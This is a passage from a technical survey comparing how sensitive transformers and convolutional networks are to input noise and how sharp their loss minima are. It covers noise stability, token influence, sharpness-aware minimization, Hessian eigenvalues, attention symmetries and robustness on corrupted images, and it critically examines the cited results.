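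$$\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^D}.$$

Haris and colleagues state this in a lemma, but the printed version has the wrong base for a logarithm. For a yes/no function, average sensitivity divided by $D$ gives a different limit.

Either average sensitivity or noise stability can give the tighter limit on a function's weight at degree 15 or above. FIRST has no weight at those degrees, and its limits are 6.7% from average sensitivity and 9.3% from noise stability with $\rho = 0.95$. For a function with 98% of its weight at degree 1 and 2% at degree 256, the limits are 41% from average sensitivity and 13% from noise stability. Noise stability gives the tighter limit here because a small amount of weight at a very high degree can account for most of the average sensitivity but has little effect on noise stability.

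On 256-token inputs, Haris and colleagues used noise stability to obtain smaller limits on the weight at high degrees for all four language models they tested. The limit fell from 0.19 to 0.02 for RoBERTa and from 0.003 to 0.0005 for GPT-2. This supports their claim that noise stability describes these models more closely, provided that both limits apply to the same function. The theory also assumes normally distributed inputs, and real text is not normally distributed.

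### What happens to stability inside a transformer

Haris and colleagues calculated how stability changes in single layers without residual connections or layer normalization. Take two standard normal numbers with correlation $\rho$, and let $\theta$ be the angle (in radians) whose cosine is $\rho$. They proved that, after a ReLU, the expected product of the two numbers is

$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

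For standard Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho = 0.9$, the expected product of the two ReLU outputs is 0.45. ReLU layers have been described as dampening stability, but much of this drop from 0.9 is only a change of scale. Even identical inputs give 0.5, because ReLU sets half of all inputs to zero. The ordinary correlation between the two outputs falls only to 0.87.

For attention, the result depends on the product of the query and key matrices. If that product is the identity matrix and the token vectors have a large number $d$ of entries, a token's score with itself is about $d$, while its scores with other tokens are of order $\sqrt{d}$. Each token then attends almost entirely to itself, so the layer becomes linear and its outputs have the same correlation $\rho$ as its inputs.

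If the product is a random matrix instead, each token attends almost entirely to one arbitrary token. Noise can change which token that is, and the outputs before and after the noise are then unrelated. Stability falls to $\rho \cdot s(\rho)$ times its maximum, where $s(\rho)$ is the probability that the same token gets the attention before and after the noise. With two tokens and $\rho = 0.9$, $s(\rho)$ is about 0.80, so the outputs have a correlation of about 0.72. With more tokens, $s(\rho)$ is lower.

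These results describe the opposite extreme from dilution, in which bounded scores spread attention over the whole input. They show that even moderate noise on each token can change the output of concentrated attention by redirecting it.

The analysis does not yet extend well to deep transformers. Haris and colleagues combined their formulas over many layers and predicted that stability would settle at a positive level, but in simulations it fell to zero whenever the value matrices shrank their inputs. They also derived upper and lower bounds on stability that hold under weaker assumptions, but for attention these contain an exponential of the query and key weights, much like Hahn's bound.

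### How many tokens a language model depends on

A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. To see whether language models resemble juntas, Haris and colleagues measured the geometric influence of each token, which is the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that token. They tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on sequences of 256 tokens.

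In each model, only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. If all tokens had equal influence, each would have 0.4%. The first and last tokens had the most influence, and no token had exactly zero influence.

Haris and colleagues contrast this concentration of influence with Friedgut's theorem, which says that a yes/no function with low average sensitivity is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. By their calculation, the theorem allows up to 1,024 such influential tokens, so they conclude that average sensitivity does not explain the concentration. This comparison proves little, because no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence in any model, and an input of 256 tokens cannot contain 1,024 influential ones. The concentration is still striking, since five such tokens account for at least half of the total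 influence.

This seems to conflict with the even sensitivity that Vasudeva and colleagues found in RoBERTa. Both studies found that the first token has an unusually large effect, so they disagree mainly about the other tokens. One possible reason is that a gradient measures how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input, whereas token-noise sensitivity records whether heavy noise changes the predicted class. The models were also trained differently, because Vasudeva and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on one task.

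### Rewarding stability during training

Haris and colleagues turned noise stability into a training method that takes one additional forward pass per step. It creates a disturbed input $Y$ by keeping each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise drawing a random token. If $M_c(X)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $c$, the new loss is

$$\text{loss} - \gamma \sum_c M_c(X)\,M_c(Y).$$

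The second term is largest when the model confidently gives the same answer to both inputs, so it rewards confidence as well as stability.

With this term, a transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 in about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. That is 27% fewer iterations, which Haris and colleagues call a 36% acceleration. They report a similar gain on sparse parities of two or three bits with some wrong labels. On next-token prediction, the model reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000. But that model was tiny, with four layers, vectors of 30 entries and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it was trained on 1,000 examples. The best results also required a search over $\rho$ and $\gamma$.

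It is unclear why the method works. In the addition task, $\rho$ was 0.25, so each number had about a 63% chance of staying the same, and at least one of the two numbers changed in roughly 60% of cases. Such a change usually alters the correct answer, so the extra term often rewarded a wrong answer on the disturbed input. The term may help by making individual examples harder to memorize, but the experiments do not test this.

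Without the extra term, the stability of a model learning a sparse parity started high and began falling towards the target function's low value well before the validation loss dropped. Vasudeva and colleagues found a corresponding rise in sensitivity when they trained a two-layer transformer on the parity of 4 bits out of 40. Sensitivity increased while accuracy was still near 50%, then settled at the correct value of 0.1 as the model learned the function. On this task, both measures track the same progress before it appears in the loss or accuracy.

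### Sensitivity to coarse and fine detail

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, criticize measures based on how much the output changes. The function $10x$ changes ten times as much as $x$ for the same change in input, but is no more complex. Token-noise sensitivity avoids this problem because it counts changed predictions, and scaling up all outputs by the same factor doesn't affect the predictions.

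Their alternative separates an image into frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and color, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The method takes two images from different classes and gradually replaces one frequency band of the first with that of the second, leaving the other bands alone. If $z_q$ is the model's score for a class at step $q$ and $x_1^k$ and $x_2^k$ are the two images' components in band $k$, sensitivity in that band is

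$$S^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_q |z_{q+1} - z_q|}{\|x_1^k - x_2^k\|}\right].$$

The final measure is low-frequency sensitivity divided by high-frequency sensitivity. A higher ratio means the model is more sensitive to coarse features relative to fine ones, which Chang and colleagues treat as a stronger bias toward simple functions. Multiplying all outputs by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

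They applied it to CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text, after further training on CIFAR-10.

| Image encoder | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

The transformer was the least sensitive in both bands, and the difference was much larger for fine detail. An earlier measure, based on the change in output between two blended images, hardly distinguished ViT-B/16 from ResNet-50. They scored 0.32 and 0.31, where higher means simpler.

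Chang and colleagues also checked whether the ratio responds to changes that should make a model simpler. Smoother activation functions raised the ratio of ResNet-50 from 1.59 to 2.42. Reducing the layer normalization multiplier in ViT-B/16 from 1.5 to 0.9 times its original value raised the ratio from 2.64 to 3.31. The earlier measure showed no consistent trend in either case.

The ratio also depends on training, so a single number for an architecture can be misleading. Before the extra training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 had a slightly stronger bias toward low frequencies than ResNet-50, based on average sensitivities over five data sets. Afterwards, ResNet-101 had a far lower ratio.

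### Changing a whole word

Tests that replace words give weaker evidence that transformers have low sensitivity. As Vasudeva and colleagues note, Bombari and Mondelli showed in 2024 that attention layers with random weights tend to be more sensitive to a changed word than fully connected layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that trained transformers and LSTMs have similar word sensitivity.

Attention can be more sensitive than a fully connected layer to a change in one word. A fully connected layer receives the vectors of all $n$ words joined end to end. If these vectors are unrelated and equally long, changing one word moves the whole input by about $\sqrt{2/n}$ of its length, or 14% for 100 words. With random weights, the layer's output usually changes by a similar proportion. An attention head's output can change much more, because a new word with a very high score can receive nearly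 all of the attention.

This is compatible with low token-noise sensitivity. Random noise may seldom point in a direction that produces such a high score, even though a large vocabulary may well contain a word that does. We can therefore infer little about the effect of the most disruptive word from average sensitivity to noise.

### Agreement between measures, and the models tested

The measures agree best on images. Noise on one patch, noise on the whole image and the frequency ratio all indicate that vision transformers are less sensitive than the convolutional networks in these studies, or prefer simpler features. This may be because independent pixel noise has equal expected energy at all frequencies, and roughly 90% or more of those frequencies lie outside the low band that Chang and colleagues use. A model that ignores fine detail will therefore tend to do well on all three measures.

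On text, transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs to noise in the embeddings, but not clearly less sensitive to changes in whole words. Haris and colleagues measured noise stability only in transformers, so their results can't be used to compare the two architectures.

These studies all compared architectures on inputs of roughly fixed size, so none tested the theory's central prediction for real data, which is about how sensitivity changes as inputs get longer. Measuring token-noise sensitivity on short and long versions of the same task would show whether one token's influence declines with input length, as the theory suggests.

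The largest model in any of these comparisons was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and Haris and colleagues measured only its influences and high-degree weight. Researchers have tested the training methods on far smaller networks. None of these studies applied any of the measures to a current frontier model. The computation required should not prevent this for models with public weights. Adding noise five times to each of 256 tokens takes 1,280 additional forward passes per text, and researchers could sample a few tokens instead. For models available only through a text interface, they would have to replace words, and transformers show the least advantage under that disturbance.

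## How flat the minima of vision and language transformers are

Training a vision transformer to be less sensitive to its input also made it less sensitive to changes in its parameters. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ViT-small on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and again with their penalty on output changes when one patch contains noise. They then added random noise $\nu$ to every parameter, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and measured sharpness in two ways:

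$$\mathrm{Sh}_{\text{output}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta+\nu}(x)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{Sh}_{\text{prediction}} = \Pr\bigl[\hat{y}_\theta(x) \neq \hat{y}_{\theta+\nu}(x)\bigr].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on image $x$, and $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ is its prediction.

| Training | Average change in output | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.166 | 0.5346 |
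| With sensitivity penalty | 9.025 | 0.3982 |

The change in output fell by 77%, but the share of changed predictions fell by only 26%. The second figure is better evidence, because shrinking all outputs to a quarter would cut the first measure by about 75% without changing any predictions. The noise was also large enough to change more than half of the ordinary model's predictions, so both figures describe the landscape some distance from the minimum rather than the curvature at it.

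The learning rate is a possible confound. Vasudeva and colleagues used 0.16 for the penalized model and 0.1 for the ordinary one. In plain gradient descent on the full training set, the higher rate would lower the limit on curvature from 20 to 12.5, so it could have made the penalized model somewhat flatter. Training both models at the same rate would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the learning rate.

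Comparing two versions of one architecture avoids many problems, because both have the same parameters and use them in the same way. The experiment suggests that a method that lowers sensitivity can also lower sharpness. It does not show that flatness caused the low sensitivity of ordinary transformers, because the researchers intervened on sensitivity, not flatness. They also did not measure the sharpness of their convolutional networks.

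Vasudeva and colleagues motivate the link with a linear model, $f_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$. Changing the input by $\Delta x$ has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta x}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

This holds for each individual change, but not for random noise. Noise of size $\sigma$ on each weight typically changes the output by $\sigma\|x\|$, whatever the weights are, while the same noise on each input entry changes it by $\sigma\|\theta\|$. A linear model with large weights is therefore more sensitive to input noise than one with small weights, but its output is no sharper. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two properties go together in transformers.

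### Vision transformers as sharper than ResNets

Comparisons between architectures are less favorable to transformers. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained several networks from scratch on ImageNet with only basic image preprocessing. The vision transformer ended in a sharper minimum than the ResNet. So did MLP-Mixer, which divides images into patches but combines them with an MLP instead of attention.

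They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. They also measured the training loss after adding random noise to all the parameters, averaged over 1,000 draws.

They then trained the same networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that Foret and colleagues had recently introduced. SAM looks for parameters $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

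$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly is too hard, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w + \hat\epsilon$, where
$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}.$$
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to $w$ and take the downhill step there:
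$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \hat\epsilon).$$

SAM favors flat regions because it minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 in each of two quadratic valleys, which have curvatures of 2 and 200 and a minimum loss of 0. If $\rho = 0.05$, the highest loss within that distance is 0.0225 in the wide valley and 0.36 in the narrow one. An ordinary optimizer minimizes only the loss at the current weights, which is 0.01 in both valleys. SAM needs two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

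The next table gives the results with and without SAM. ImageNet-C tests accuracy on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss | Loss after noise | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-152, SAM | 42.0 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3% | 52.2% |
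| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| Mixer-B/16, SAM | 22.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4% | 48.8% |

With ordinary training, the vision transformer's largest eigenvalue was about four times the ResNet's. (The paper's text describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", which the table does not support.) The two models differed more under random noise. The transformer's loss was 6.66, close to the 6.9 of a model that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. The transformer had therefore lost nearly everything it had learned, while the ResNet kept much of its ability.

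SAM reversed the order on both measures. The transformer's largest eigenvalue fell to half the ResNet's, and noise then raised its loss by 0.14, compared with 1.26 for the ResNet. The same architecture can therefore end in minima whose largest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 35, so it is hard to say that transformers as such have flat or sharp minima.

SAM also improved the transformer far more than the ResNet, adding 5.3 points versus 0.8 on ImageNet and 9.9 versus 2.2 on ImageNet-C. The benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. With a tenth of the training images, SAM raised the transformer's accuracy from 32.8% to 46.1%. With pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k, it added only 1.4 points.

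When Chen and colleagues removed softmax from the transformer, its largest eigenvalue rose to 1,236 and its accuracy fell to 70.5%, although it fitted the training data better. Softmax forces the attention weights to sum to one, and the theory of dilution depends on this constraint. The result suggests that the constraint also makes the minimum flatter, but the researchers did not measure sensitivity to the input.

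### Steepest direction or average direction

The same model can look sharp by one measure and flat by the other. Chen and colleagues trained another ViT-B/16 with strong data augmentation, which blends and distorts the training images. Its accuracy was 79.6%, almost as high as with SAM. Its largest eigenvalue was 1,659, more than twice that of the ordinary transformer, but its loss after random noise was only 1.23.

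For small noise of size $\sigma$ on each parameter, the expected rise in loss at a minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues. ViT-B/16 has 87 million parameters and as many eigenvalues. If these averaged 0.001, they would sum to 87,000, and an eigenvalue of 1,659 would contribute less than 2% of that. The loss can therefore be very steep in one direction and flat in nearly all the others.

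Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns the average over random directions, so the loss after noise is more relevant here than the largest eigenvalue, which matters more for the stability of training. Augmentation and SAM both made the transformer much flatter as measured by the loss after noise.

### The case that attention flattens the landscape

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, reached the opposite conclusion about architecture. They trained small vision transformers and a ResNet-50 with strong augmentation, mainly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They computed the five largest Hessian eigenvalues on batches of 16 images. The transformer's eigenvalues were smaller in magnitude than the ResNet's at several stages of training.

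Their explanation is that attention smooths by replacing each vector with a weighted average with positive weights, much as a blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. The same researchers had earlier found that adding a simple blur to a convolutional network also flattens its loss landscape.

But many of the transformer's eigenvalues were negative, compared with only a few of the ResNet's. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the model is not at a local minimum. Park and Kim argue that negative eigenvalues make transformers harder to train on small data sets. Larger data sets reduced the number of negative eigenvalues early in training. Averaging the final vectors of all patches, instead of using one special token for the answer, had the same effect and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

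On CIFAR-100, a vision transformer had a flatter minimum than a ResNet-18 but misclassified more of the test images (30.4% against 22.0%), even though its training loss was lower (2.17 against 2.31). If flatness were enough for good generalization, the transformer should have misclassified fewer.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Park and Kim used smaller models and images. They also calculated curvature for the loss that training minimizes, which includes weight decay and augmented images, and they warn that leaving these out gives incorrect results. Weight decay can hardly be the reason, since at their strength of 0.05 it adds only 0.05 to each eigenvalue. Augmentation is a more plausible cause, although it raised the largest eigenvalue in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

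The largest eigenvalue also depends on batch size. On average, it is at least as large on a small batch as on the full training set, because each batch can have its own direction of greatest curvature. If batches differ more for one architecture than for the other, this could change which one appears flatter. Applying both procedures to the same trained models would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

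*Transforming medical imaging with Transformers?* (2022), a review, supports Park and Kim with plots for two medical tasks, aligning images and outlining structures in them. Each plot shows the loss on a plane through the trained parameters $\theta$,

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L(\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta),$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are two random directions. This is weak evidence, because a plane covers only two of millions of dimensions. How steep it looks also depends on the length of the directions relative to the weights.

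### How a model can be insensitive but sharp

Together, the results of Vasudeva and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary vision transformers are less sensitive than ResNets but sit in sharper minima. Neither study measured both properties in the same pair of architectures, so this is an inference from different models.

The sharpness theorem is consistent with this combination. It sets a lower bound on sharpness for transformers that compute highly sensitive functions of very long inputs, but no upper bound for insensitive transformers, and it does not cover ResNets. The toy model $a \cdot b \cdot x$ with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$ has low sensitivity at a sharp parameter setting.

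Even if the theorem applied to images, ViT-small's token-noise sensitivity of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 would give a lower bound on sharpness of only about 0.005, compared with close to 1 for PARITY.

Weight sharing helps to explain how a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Chen and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue for separate parts of ViT-B/16 and found 300 for the layer that turns patches into vectors, 44 for the first transformer block and 27 for the last. The patch layer applies the same matrix to all 196 patches of an image, so a change to that matrix shifts 196 vectors at once, whereas token noise disturbs only one.

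Attention dilutes a change to one patch, because that patch gets only a small share of the attention, but it does not dilute a change that shifts every patch in the same way, because the shares add up to one. With equal attention, shifting all 196 vectors moves their average 196 times as far as shifting one of them. A model can therefore tolerate the loss of a patch and still be fragile to a small error in its shared weights. This argument shows only that the combination is possible. It does not explain why a transformer would be sharper than a ResNet, because convolutional networks also share weights across positions.

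### Same function, different sharpness

Comparing architectures is also difficult because common measures of sharpness can take very different values for networks that make identical predictions, as Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, but a large enough constant makes almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp.

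Attention allows many more such changes. Let $Q$ and $K$ be the query and key matrices of a head. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = (Qy_i)^\top (Ky_j) = y_i^\top Q^\top K y_j.$$

Now multiply the keys by any invertible matrix $M$ and the queries by its inverse transpose, $(M^{-1})^\top$. The new score is

$$y_i^\top Q^\top M^{-1} M K y_j = y_i^\top Q^\top K y_j,$$

which is the same as before. All attention weights, and therefore all predictions, stay the same.

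The choice of $M$ changes the sharpness. Suppose that the two token vectors, the query and the key all have length 1, and that each weight in $Q$ and $K$ receives noise of size $\sigma$. For small noise, the score then changes by about $1.4\sigma$. If $M$ multiplies every key by 10, the queries shrink to a tenth of their length, and the same noise changes the score by about $10\sigma$. Most of this change comes from noise in the query matrix, because the longer key magnifies it.

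For a head with queries and keys of 64 entries, $M$ has 4,096 entries that can vary freely. The matrices that produce and read out the head's values allow another 4,096. A standard ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, so its parameters can move in about 1.2 million independent directions without changing its output.

The effect of weight size on curvature matters less when two models have weights of similar size. For example, Chen and colleagues found that SAM increased the vision transformer's parameter norm by 31%, from 269 to 354, which makes noise of a fixed size smaller relative to the weights. If only the relative size of the noise mattered, this increase would lower the curvature by a factor of 1.7. The largest eigenvalue fell by a factor of 35, so the overall increase in weight size cannot explain most of the change. A flatter minimum can therefore have larger weights.

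### Adaptive sharpness and generalization

Adaptive sharpness partly corrects for rescaling by allowing larger changes to larger weights. In the worst-case version, it is

$$\max_{\|\epsilon / |w|\| \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w),$$

where the division takes place separately for each weight. Multiplying the keys by 10 and dividing the queries by 10 then has no effect, because the permitted changes grow and shrink with the weights.

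However, this correction fails when $M$ mixes the entries of a key. Suppose that a query and a key are both $(1, 1)$, so their score is 2. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the key into $(11, 1)$ and the query into $(1, -9)$. The score is now $11 - 9$, which is still 2. With independent errors of 1% in all four numbers, the original score is typically off by 0.02, but the new one by 0.20. The model's function has not changed, yet errors in proportion to the weights do ten times as much damage.

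Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness mostly in transformers for images and text, including vision transformers trained from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization depending on the task. In several cases, sharper models did better on data that differed from their training data.

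These findings make it risky to treat flatness as a sign of quality, and Vasudeva and colleagues cite them as a caveat to the common belief that flatter minima generalize better. The success of SAM doesn't prove that belief, because SAM may improve a model for reasons other than the curvature at the end of training. Strong augmentation improved the transformer's accuracy almost as much as SAM did, but more than doubled its largest eigenvalue.

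Da Silva and colleagues argued in 2025 that the weak correlation came from the measure, not from flatness itself. They treated all parameter settings related by the attention symmetries as a single point. Sharpness then measures how much the loss can rise within a given distance of that point, where moving along a symmetry adds no distance. Adaptive sharpness is a first-order approximation of this measure. When they included higher-order terms, they found strong correlations with generalization in transformers for both images and text.

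This result suggests that earlier comparisons failed partly because they mixed real differences with arbitrary ones. None of the comparisons above between transformers and ResNets removes all these symmetries. The result does not by itself mean that flatter transformers generalize better, because a strong correlation can be positive or negative.

### Curvature in large language models

Until recently, most measurements of curvature came from small networks. Finding the largest Hessian eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations, and fast attention software often does not supply the second derivatives that the calculation needs. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, therefore measured how far a model can move along its next update before the loss increases. If $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate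 at which the loss increases, their critical sharpness is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

Critical sharpness equals the curvature in a simple valley, by the stability limit for gradient descent. In a network, it is roughly a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with more weight on directions where the gradient is large, so it can be well below the largest eigenvalue. Measuring it usually takes five or six forward passes, using a search that first doubles or halves the learning rate and then narrows the interval.

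Kalra and colleagues measured the critical sharpness of saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell rapidly early in training, then rose throughout the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and during a later stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text.

The learning-rate schedule can explain much of this rise. For Adam with weight decay $\gamma$ and momentum $\beta_1$, the stability limit on the rescaled curvature is

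$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this is almost exactly the $38/\eta$ that Cohen and colleagues observed. By the end of pretraining, OLMo-2's schedule had reduced the learning rate to about 19% of its peak, which raises the limit about fivefold. In smaller language models, Kalra and colleagues saw curvature fall while the learning rate rose, stay near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rise again when the learning rate fell.

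As training continues, these models settle in regions that are flat enough for the current step size, rather than moving towards ever flatter ones. Smaller steps let them enter sharper regions, so a claim that training favors flat minima should specify the learning rate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training tends to find deeper ones with a lower loss.

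A language model's measured sharpness also depends on the direction in which its weights change. Kalra and colleagues calculated updates from a mixture of mathematical and general text, then measured how large those updates could be before they increased the loss on various tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, critical sharpness was about ten times as high for general text as for the other tasks. A mixture with about 70% general text allowed the largest updates without increasing any of the losses.

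They then trained the model on 1 billion more tokens, using different data mixtures and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest when the updates were large enough to move the model out of the region of low pretraining loss, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was best preserved when the model stayed in that region. Whether sharpness is a disadvantage therefore depends on which abilities the model needs to keep.

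Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage to language models that had been pretrained on more tokens. After fine-tuning, a model pretrained for longer could also perform worse than one whose pretraining had stopped earlier. Because the noise is random, the noise test is closer to the theorem's average-direction sharpness than critical sharpness is. The results also suggest that a lower pretraining loss can come with greater sensitivity to changes in the parameters.

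Direct estimates of curvature along random directions are still hard to interpret. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) measured the curvature of the language model Qwen3-8B on film-review sentences in 8,000 random directions, and found values from strongly negative to strongly positive. The negative values are not surprising, since the model had not reached a minimum for this task. But the ranges in the paper are inconsistent, and its step size was only 0.0001. A standard three-point estimate divides by the square of the step, so a rounding error of 0.001 in the loss would appear as a curvature of 100,000.

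None of these studies of language models also measured sensitivity to the input. This could be done with the saved versions of OLMo-2, which come from one architecture and one training run. If token-noise sensitivity stayed low while critical sharpness rose, this would show that low sensitivity and flatness can occur separately, without the problems of comparing architectures. If both rose, it would be worth testing whether lowering the learning rate causes both changes.

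## Whether low sensitivity and flatness make models robust

On bit strings, low sensitivity does guarantee robustness to random noise. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a limit for any yes/no function $f$ whose sensitivity is at most $S_{\max}$ on every string. Take a random string $x$ and make a noisy copy $x'$ by keeping each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise replacing it with a coin toss. Then

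$$\Pr[f(x) \neq f(x')] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \rho^{\,S_{\max}^2}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, each bit flips with probability 5%. A function with a maximum sensitivity of 1, such as FIRST, changes its answer at most 5% of the time. The limit rises to 17% for a maximum sensitivity of 2 and 46% for a maximum of 5, which is close to the 50% expected if the new answer were unrelated to the old one.

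The proof uses noise stability. Since noise multiplies the weight at degree $k$ by $\rho^k$, the stability is at least $\rho^D$, where $D$ is the highest degree in the function. Vasudeva and colleagues then apply Huang's 2019 theorem that $D$ is at most $S_{\max}^2$.

### A better bound from average sensitivity

This result is almost uninformative for MAJORITY on 101 bits. The maximum sensitivity is 51, so the exponent is 51² = 2,601 and the bound is 50%, but noise of this strength changes the answer only about 14% of the time. The bound is loose because it depends on the most sensitive strings, even if they are rare, and allows for a function with all its weight at the highest possible degree.

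Average sensitivity gives a more useful limit, and the argument needs no Fourier analysis. Apply the noise to one bit at a time. Before every step the string is still uniformly random, and bit $i$ flips with probability $(1-\rho)/2$ whatever the string is. Such a flip changes the output with a probability equal to the influence of bit $i$. The final output can differ from the original only if it changed at some step, so adding up the steps gives

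$$\Pr[f(x) \neq f(x')] \;\le\; \frac{1-\rho}{2}\, as(f),$$

where $as(f)$ is the average sensitivity. The next table compares the two limits at $\rho = 0.9$.

| Function | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Limit from maximum | Limit from average | Actual chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| OR, 10 bits | 10 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| MAJORITY, 101 bits | 51 | 8.0 | 50% | 40% | about 14% |
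| PARITY, 101 bits | 101 | 101 | 50% | none | 50% |

OR has one highly sensitive string, the string of all zeros, and that is enough to ruin the limit based on the maximum.

When average sensitivity is above 1, the degrees give a tighter limit on the chance of a change. O'Donnell and Tan write noise stability as the average of $\rho^k$ over the degrees $k$, weighted by the squared coefficients. Because $\rho^k$ is a convex function of $k$, this average is at least $\rho^{as(f)}$, where $as(f)$ is the average degree, which equals the average sensitivity. The chance of a change is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho^{as(f)})$, or 29% for MAJORITY. Average sensitivity never exceeds maximum sensitivity, so this limit is never weaker than the one Vasudeva and colleagues prove.

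These guarantees do not carry over directly to photographs or text. The step-by-step argument works only because a uniformly random string is still uniformly random after a flip. A photograph with one noisy patch is no longer an ordinary photograph, so token-noise sensitivity measured on clean images does not limit the effect of adding noise to a second patch. For real data, experiments have to establish the link between sensitivity and robustness.

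### Corrupted photographs

Vasudeva and colleagues tested the link between low sensitivity and robustness on CIFAR-10-C, using 14 kinds of corruption from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as compression. They report results for the two mildest of the data set's five severity levels. Both of their vision transformers, ViT-small and ViT-simple, were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all of the corruptions. They had also measured the token-noise sensitivity of these four networks and found it far lower in the transformers.

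Four networks are too few to establish a correlation, since they also differ in architecture, learning rate and much else. The experiment that trained ViT-small to be less sensitive is more informative. This was done by adding noise to whole training images or by penalizing changes in the output when one patch was noisy. Both methods improved accuracy on various corruptions without changing the architecture. The learning rates differed here as well, at 0.1 for ordinary training, 0.16 with the penalty and 0.2 with noisy images. Ordinary training at 0.2 would help show whether the higher rate produced some of the improvement.

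The gains were largest for noise and blur. The gain on noise is unsurprising, because the first method trains the model on images with Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10-C then tests it on noisy images. Blur and noise both obscure fine detail more than coarse features. Independent noise does so because it has the same expected energy at every frequency, while photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A model that learns to classify noisy images must therefore rely on coarse features, which a mild blur leaves mostly intact.

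Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that training image classifiers with Gaussian noise made them more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies, but less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog and changes in contrast, which mainly affect coarse features. Noise training therefore helps with some corruptions besides noise, but it can make a model less robust to corruptions that affect the part of the image the model has learned to depend on.

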